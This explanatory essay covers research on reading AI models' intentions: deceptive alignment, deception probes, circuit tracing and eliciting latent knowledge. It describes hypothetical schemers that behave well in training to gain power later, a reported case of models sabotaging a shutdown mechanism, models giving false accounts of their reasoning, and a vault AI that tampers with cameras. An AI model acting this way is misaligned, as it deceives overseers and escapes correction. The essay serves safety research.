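# Reading a model's intentions: mechanistic transparency, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training

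## What it means to read a model's intentions

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Its developers can observe what it does, but they did not design the internal process that produces this behaviour and usually know little about it. Reading a model's intentions means examining that process to find out whether the model behaves well because it has the aims its developers wanted or because good behaviour serves some other aim, which could lead to different behaviour later. Three research directions pursue this goal. Mechanistic transparency traces the computation inside the network, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tries to get a model to report what it knows, and relaxed adversarial training searches for descriptions of situations in which the model would misbehave.

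### Why behaviour leaves the motive open

Ajeya Cotra, in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, explained the difficulty with a story about hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must choose an adult to run it, based on a work trial or interview that the child designs, without résumés or references. Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers have agendas of their own and want the job for its wealth and power. The child can ask each candidate to explain a strategy but cannot judge which strategy is sound, and a Schemer will say whatever gets the job. A trial period is no more reliable, because a Schemer can behave perfectly until it ends.

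The child stands for the developers, and the hiring process stands for training, which adjusts a network little by little towards whatever scores well. Because training rewards outward behaviour, it could produce any of the three. The same ambiguity arises where nobody suspects a motive. If every training example of an invented object, a "thneeb", is red and has the same shape, a network can score perfectly by recognising either the colour or the shape. People tend to go by shape, while networks usually go by colour, and the training data doesn't show either to be wrong.

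Cotra's example of how this could produce a Schemer is a model being trained to design drugs. Early on, a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always improves its designs, so the model comes to pursue that understanding as its aim. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is a model in training, which is called situational awareness. It can now infer that the developers would train its aim away if it pursued that aim openly. From then on it acts exactly as a Saint would, until the developers can no longer correct it.

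This is usually called deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different aim later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger distinguished it from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that copies a common human bug into its code, although it could write the correct function, is dishonest in a loose sense but has no ulterior purpose. A deceptively aligned model behaves well because of such a purpose, and Hubinger called it "behaviorally indistinguishable during training" from a model that really has the intended aims. Training could produce either model, depending on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger conceded that researchers understand these biases poorly.

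The argument shows that deceptive alignment is possible and would be hard to see. How likely it is is a matter of judgement. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and situational awareness, trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He put the chance that such a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later at about 25%, a personal estimate, not a measured one. His main reason for worry is that a model with any of a very wide variety of aims could benefit from performing well in training as a means to those aims, while a non-schemer would need much more specific aims to perform well. Against this, a schemer has to do extra reasoning that may lower its performance, and performing well may fail to protect its aim, because training keeps changing the network anyway. Some researchers reject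 an earlier step in the argument. They expect advanced models to act largely out of habit, or with goals confined to a narrow context, and think the comparison to job candidates makes models seem too human.

Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too. In a position paper on research into human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list several processes that can produce the same alarming output: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, applying a learned heuristic such as "finish the task", or pursuing a genuine internal goal. In one experiment they discuss, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task. A method that could read motives would therefore help show when a model has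 no harmful intent, as well as when it does.

### Looking inside: the basic terms

A network's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the example prompt "New Orleans is in" in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A language model turns each word of the prompt into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists through a series of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word, ideally a high one for "Louisiana". Researchers who can see the weights and activations have white-box access, and those who can see only inputs and outputs have black-box access.

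A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using one to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. If activations had only two numbers each, every sentence would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and a linear probe for truth would be a straight line with the true sentences mostly on one side. The line may separate the dots by something other than truth. Gupta and colleagues warn of a similar problem with deception probes, which can react to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary in honest text.

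A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To find features without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of directions *d* from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Training pushes nearly all the coefficients *a* to zero. For a sentence about fog in San Francisco, the few nonzero ones might belong to directions for the city, the bridge and the weather. Researchers can test what a direction does by steering, which means adding it to the activations or removing it and watching the output. If a model stops refusing requests when a direction is removed, that direction plays a part in producing refusals. A probe alone can only show that the direction and the refusals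 occur together.

The most common measure of a detector's success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives two deceptive replies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest replies 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Users must also choose a threshold above which the detector flags a reply. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags one of the two honest replies, a false positive rate of 50%. Much lower rates can still be too high when deception is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a false positive rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for every real case, even if the detector catches every deceptive reply.

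Because confirmed cases of hidden motives are scarce, much of this research relies on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw in order to test detection methods. A simple model organism gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

### What a belief or an aim could be in a network

Finding a concept in a model's activations is not enough to identify an intention. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the full proposition is still not enough, he argues, because the system may believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it while reasoning. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes. Some are active at a given moment,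 and in a network these would lie in the activations. Others are standing attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and would lie in the weights. A probe that reads activations may therefore miss a goal that nothing in the current input has triggered.

Researchers disagree about whether such words apply to networks at all. Sceptics object that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selected for with how the system manages it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate, cohere logically with the system's other representations, work uniformly across subjects, and be in use when the model produces its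 output. For readers who find "belief" too loaded, Chalmers suggests looser counterparts that do not presuppose a mind. For example, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, start from behaviour instead. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Knowing any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third. This works fairly well for animals, because biologists can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing and infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs also shift with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini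 that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to abandon that identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers were not lies.

Deception comes in grades. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who could not be fooled. Only the poker player's bluff is strategic deception, the kind that matters for deceptive alignment. Thormann (2026), in a conference presentation, gives the conditions for it: the deceiver causes another agent to believe something false, itself believes it to be false, and acts because it wants the other agent to hold that belief and expects the act to produce it. By this standard, the model that misleads Alice is probably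 closer to the opossum, and a detector that catches it may have learned to recognise a reflex rather than strategic deception.

### The gap between aims and algorithms

A deception detector has to identify a model's aims, for example that "the model is trying to mislead the user". Interpretability research instead produces descriptions of the algorithm the model runs, such as "this direction, when active, raises the probability of these words". In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how one kind of description translates into the other, and that more interpretability results alone would not yield a reliable detector.

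In the convenient case, a single internal variable corresponds to the mental state. The refusal direction comes close, since its value can stand in for the statement that the model has decided to refuse. But a state might consist of many simpler ones, or the network might implement it in several overlapping ways depending on how a question is worded. It might also have no separate representation. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move beats another, but that knowledge comes from the search as a whole and isn't stored anywhere in particular. Looking for the deception feature could be like the mistake in an example that Angelou and Smith borrow from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, where a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

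Even without the theory, researchers could train a probe on examples of deceptive and honest behaviour to find whatever distinguishes the two. Such a probe may well work, but it needs correctly labelled examples, and labelling a reply as strategically deceptive already requires a judgement about beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues contend that the field lacks examples it can label with confidence. They argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on serious ones, though they do not predict that the detectors will fail.

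### Three ways of reading a model

Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) imagines a company training a powerful model called Alex on human feedback, and argues that Alex would learn to behave in whatever way earns reward. In the appendices, Cotra considers staging temptations, such as an apparent chance to hack the scoring system, and penalising Alex for taking them. This would make Alex more cautious. But a model that learns things no human knows, such as an undiscovered software vulnerability, will eventually meet opportunities it can be confident nobody staged. To stop Alex from taking those too, people would have to keep up with everything it learns or be able to "read Alex's mind". Cotra names mechanistic transparency, ELK and relaxed adversarial training as approaches to mind-reading, and calls all three early-stage.

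Mechanistic transparency is the attempt to find out what computation produced a given behaviour, and whether that computation includes a plan or a goal. If it succeeded, an engineer could follow the steps from input to output through the network's circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out particular operations, and see whether a helpful answer depends on a calculation about avoiding correction. Chris Olah and his collaborators developed much of the early method, and in 2019 Hubinger set out Olah's case for its value to safety.

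Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows but leaves out of its answers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed it in a 2021 report. The goal is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions from another model's internal state, to act as a direct translator of what that model represents as true. The danger is that the reporter instead becomes a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person with the available evidence would believe. ELK concerns knowledge rather than motives, but a model that carries out a hidden plan presumably represents some facts about what it is doing, and an honest reporter could disclose them.

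Relaxed adversarial training is meant to find any situation in which a model would behave unacceptably and train the model against it. Ordinary adversarial training needs concrete inputs that provoke the failure, and nobody can build a convincing fake of every dangerous opportunity. The relaxed version, which Paul Christiano and Hubinger developed in 2019, replaces these inputs with pseudo-inputs, or descriptions of situations. An overseer estimates how likely the model would be to misbehave if a description were true, and training reduces that likelihood. The method would succeed if a thorough search found no description under which serious misbehaviour remained likely. Because a described situation produces no behaviour to observe, the overseer has to base the estimate on the model's internals, so the estimate can be no better than the available means of reading them.

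## Tracing plans and goals through a network's circuits

Mechanistic transparency relies on the fact that a network's weights determine how it responds to any input. If researchers could translate the weights into an algorithm that people can follow, they could search it for the parts of a goal, such as predictions of the results of different actions and a rule for choosing between them. So far, researchers have come close to this only for small networks. In large language models, they can trace parts of the computation behind individual answers.

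### From explaining parts to ruling out deception

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger described four benefits that Olah hoped for, while stressing that the account was his own interpretation. Olah mainly hoped that developers would audit models before releasing them. They would inspect what a model had learned, and if they found a dangerous substitute for the intended aim, they would discard the model and train another. Ideally they would repeat this as they built more capable systems, to catch problems early. Olah's team, then at OpenAI, practised with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example by making it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

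Olah also hoped that engineers who understood why their models worked would design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. He hoped, too, that people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. His last idea was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model only to predict, never let it act, and learn about the world by inspecting what it had learned. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents and placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

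Auditing of this kind works, Hubinger added, as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger laid out what it would take to drop that condition. He distinguished best-case transparency, which means understanding some chosen part of a model, from worst-case transparency, which means establishing whether a property exists anywhere in it. Deceptive alignment calls for worst-case transparency, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate. The tree has eight levels, each describing something researchers would be able to do:

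1. Explain most of the important parts of a trained model.
2. Explain how and why those parts formed during training.
3. Use the tools' readings as a training target for one part of a model, without the training merely fooling the tools.
4. Determine whether a property exists anywhere in a model that is not trying to evade the tools.
5. Explain how model-wide properties develop in a non-deceptive model.
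6. Train model-wide properties into or out of a non-deceptive model.
7. Explain how model-wide properties develop in a deceptive model.
8. Train model-wide properties into or out of a deceptive model.

Hubinger uses an example to explain why training against the tools is hard. Suppose the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and its developers train it until the tools no longer show this. The model may have stopped caring, or training may have changed it in a way the tools miss. In 2022 Hubinger called progress on even the third level "essentially nonexistent". He thought the sixth level was the point at which solving alignment would come within reach, because it would make relaxed adversarial training workable for models that never become deceptive.

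The first level offers no guarantee against deception. Deceptive computation could occur in parts that nobody has explained, or in the interactions between parts that researchers understand individually. A model that predicted it would be inspected could also make detection harder by rarely reasoning about deception. Most circuit research since then, including the work on language models, belongs to this level.

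### A planner in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, researchers introduced a type of network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that learned to play it very well. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results without giving it a model for predicting the effects of its moves. The network still behaved like a planner. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. But elaborate rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

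In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network to find out whether it plans. They counted it as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and used the evaluations in choosing its moves. The network played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It had three layers, each of which ran three times per move and kept 32 activations for each square of the board. Because the activations followed the layout of the board, they guessed that the network might store its plan square by square.

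They looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each concept had five possible values, namely up, down, left, right and never. A probe took the list of 32 activations *g* at one square and calculated a score for each value *k*:

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. Five such lists make only 160 numbers, which is probably too few for the probe to compute the plan by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes far outperformed probes given the raw board instead of the activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares improved the predictions very little, so the information was mostly at the square it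 described.

The probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often several grew at once. In some puzzles they first followed an obvious but blocked path, then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network extra computation, the predictions increasingly matched the player's later behaviour.

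These routes might still have been a by-product with no influence on the moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The network normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for a step onto the long route where that route began:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, other interventions added random directions of similar size. The experiment used 200 puzzles for the player's route and 200 for a box's route.

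| Layer changed | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates are high for the player's route in every layer. They are lower for the box's route, especially in the first layer, and the comparison with random directions is less clear there because the random directions' results varied widely. The plan also appeared in training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking. In checkpoints from the first 50 million moves, this benefit became reliable only once probes could read the two concepts well.

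The probes showed that the network had a plan and used it, but not how it made the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of that question for another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels (each layer keeps 32 activations per square, one per channel) and found that 59 held the plan directly. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59. Changing the channels also redirected the network more reliably than using the probes did, with success rates of 86.3% against 82.5% for box movements and 53.2% against 20.7% for the player's. The probes had given some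 weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

The network builds its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One set of kernels starts routes at the boxes and targets. Another extends each route one square at a time, with a bias toward straight lines. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along a blocked route until that route disappears and another can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other and the slightly stronger one survives. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. The network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 puzzle.

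Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. This description depends on reading the channel activations as a rough estimate of how good each move is, and they acknowledge that the activations differ from a standard estimate in several ways. Their comparison with the training reward is more directly relevant to reading aims. Training penalised every step, and the network does prefer short routes, so an observer who saw only its behaviour might wrongly conclude that it has the harmless aim of keeping routes short. But its route channels do not represent length. It tends to choose the shorter route because that route usually connects box and target first, and they used this to make it take the longer one.

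This is the kind of explanation mechanistic transparency is meant to provide, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. But their account is partial, because they could not label 21 channels. Their work was also easier because the network's activations kept the shape of the board, and everyone already knew the goal.

### Attribution graphs in a language model

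A language model has no game board to match its activations against. Its individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, and researchers think this is partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To work around this problem, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to one particular output and how strongly each influenced the others.

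They begin by training a substitute for part of the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At layer *l*, it reads the model's activations *x* and turns them into a list of feature activations *a*, nearly all of them zero. It then reproduces the output *y* of that layer's neurons from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

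*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*W*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*y*ₗ ≈ *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and training adjusts the weights *W* and *D* to reproduce *y* closely with few active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. About 235 features were active at each word or word fragment. For a smaller research model, the substitute gave the same most likely next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

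Errors of that size would spoil an explanation, so the next step is to correct the substitute for the prompt under study. At each point, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the features failed to reproduce as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and its features now influence each other in a simple way. The influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is the activation of *s* times the weight of the connection between them:

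*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature. A feature's total input is the sum of all the contributions to it.

A complete graph can have millions of connections. A pruning program cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the explanation, and researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The result is a hypothesis, since the substitute model might reach the same output through a different mechanism. Researchers therefore test it by suppressing or activating the features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

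*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

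Lindsey and colleagues illustrate planning with a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked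 a feature for the word.

Other graphs showed that the model sometimes explained an answer differently from how it had reached it. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the result, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Tracing can expose a false account of the model's reasoning, though neither case involved a lasting hidden aim.

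Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

### What the method misses

Sparse features make superposition manageable, but they don't always match the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. The transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones, and larger transcoders tended to split concepts more finely. A transcoder could split a concept such as deception in the same way. Researchers currently group such features by hand, and some have proposed dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow features.

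Error nodes are a more direct gap, because they influence other nodes but their contents are unexplained. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Transcoders do worse on unusual inputs, which is a problem if a model behaves badly only in unusual situations. Larger transcoders have smaller errors, and tests on the original model can confirm a mechanism despite the errors. But these tests are coarse, and the substitute's predictions of a change's effects are much less accurate many layers after the change.

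Because the graphs held attention fixed, they also couldn't show why the model moved information from one word to another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified that option, 1945, as correct. Within months, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and include them in the graphs.

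The work is also slow. Even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes and take a long time to understand, and it covers only one prompt. Hubinger replied in the tech tree that scale is the only obstacle to explaining most parts of a model, and that more researchers and partial automation could overcome it. Olah had likewise argued in 2019 that a translated network might be as long as the code of the Linux operating system and people could still understand it. He expected larger models to become easier to interpret, because they could form clearer concepts, until they went beyond human level and their concepts became alien. Lindsey and colleagues found richer abstractions in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, which fits the first part of that prediction. But their most consistent finding was that even simple requests involved complex computation.

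An aim may also lack a single location in the network, as Angelou and Smith warned about deception. Lindsey and colleagues found that several mechanisms almost always contribute to an answer in parallel. In a model in which Anthropic had planted an objective, some of the resulting behaviour ran through features connected with the objective and some bypassed them. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes is a clearer case. It came from the timing of the whole process, so a search for a "short route" feature would have found nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain the preference only because they understood most of the algorithm.

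Proving that a model has no hidden aim is harder still. It would require a nearly complete explanation of the model, including features that are inactive on the prompts tested. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their own method would miss the computation that matters for safety. If it found no problem, they would lower their estimate of the danger only very modestly. Hubinger suggested practising on auditing games, which test whether a team can find a flaw wherever it is. Success at these games would be useful evidence of how often a method catches flaws that people have planted, but it would not prove that a model has no concealed flaw.

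### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

These gaps have divided researchers over whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that other methods would probably do better wherever people wanted to use interpretability, particularly against deceptive alignment. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team tested whether the autoencoders' features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Probes built on the features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, and the team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research. That month, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), discussed the fading enthusiasm for the technique in the talk *White-box Methods for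 AI Control* and contrasted two philosophies for the field, scientific understanding and practical problem-solving.

Two months later, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) went further. Nanda does not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe. His reasons are the errors in interpretability methods, the lack of a known right answer to compare their results with, and the difficulty of showing that deception is absent. He accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around behavioural tests, but objects to holding those tests to a strict standard while treating interpretability as the only right approach. He proposes combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability and methods such as staging situations that tempt a model to reveal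 its intent.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in summary that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. By December 2025, his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team would instead choose problems with a measurable result on today's models and a connection to a specific safety goal. It cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's recognition that it was being tested, where simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods.

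Lindsey and colleagues give the main argument for continuing the more ambitious work. A probe can test a hypothesis that someone already has, but they expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest part and will get harder as models grow more capable. The DeepMind experiment compared methods on a category the researchers had chosen in advance, so it gives little evidence about which method is better at finding something nobody expected. The planned rhyme and the parallel routes to a sum are examples of such discoveries. Lindsey and colleagues say they would not have guessed these mechanisms, though they admit this judgement is subjective.

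Other defenders emphasise what full understanding would make possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that developers can currently find ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information only by trying them. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically. Hubinger argued in the tech tree that developers who cannot observe how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try, and he doubted that people could. These arguments explain why success would be valuable but give no reason to think it more likely.

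The disagreement is partly about which goal to judge the work by. Nanda thinks interpretability is still worth funding because it can make a set of defences more reliable, and Lindsey and colleagues agree that their present method could not support a guarantee. They differ over whether the remaining gaps will shrink enough to matter. Researchers can close particular gaps, as they did by adding attention to the graphs, but they still can't explain most prompts, and part of each graph remains unexplained. By 2026, developers had included interpretability in the checks they run on frontier models before release. It supplements behavioural tests there, which is close to the role it has in Nanda's portfolio of defences.

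## The SmartVault problem: getting a model to report what it knows

To trace a circuit, people have to understand the computation inside a model. With eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), they would only have to understand a reporter's answers. The reporter is hard to train because nobody can check its answers to the questions that matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained this difficulty with a thought experiment about a diamond.

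### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators, such as motorised locks. An AI operates them because no person could combine them well enough to stop a skilled thief. The AI's core is the predictor, a network that takes the video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A planner searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly. People can't follow most of the sequences, but they can see whether a video shows the diamond on its pedestal.

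Suppose a thief puts a picture of the undisturbed room in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The video looks the same as if the vault had stopped him, so the planner has no reason to prefer actions that would have stopped him. It might choose actions that tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The planner could do this without a hostile aim, because it selects actions only by whether people will like the resulting video.

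The owner could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not enough. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position. They would rather use what the predictor already represents. To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must have taken the screen into account somewhere in its computation, and this knowledge of the screen is the latent knowledge they want to elicit.

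They therefore give the predictor a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no even though the video shows a diamond, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations that people can judge with confidence. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. People label these cases, and the developers hope the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that nobody can judge.

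To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities for their values. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

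A direct translator converts one net into the other. It finds the points where the predictor's net places the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The following cases show where the two agree:

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
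|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | No | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it behind a perfect picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the loss is the number of answers that differ from the person's labels, both reporters have a loss of zero on the three training cases, so training favours neither. Their answers differ only on the fourth case. Adding that case to the training data would make matters worse, because the person would label it "yes". The direct translator's correct answer would then increase its loss to one, and training would favour the human simulator.

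The same ambiguity arises with chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, and that answers yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works and how people label the data, in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. Unless the builder can show that this world is implausible or inconsistent, the builder needs a new strategy.

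The breaker's world can be unlikely, but the failure must be clear. The question must concern something concrete, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor must know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define "know", but they count a case as clear when, for example, the predictor correctly forecasts the visible effects of a theft while the reporter answers that no theft happened.

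They set this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. The game also lets researchers examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build one. But it doesn't measure how often a strategy would fail. A method that loses to an invented case could still work on every model anyone actually trains.

#### Better labels

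The builder first proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the video. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. The breaker answers that the reporter could instead imitate someone who checks all hundred. That reporter would score perfectly in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

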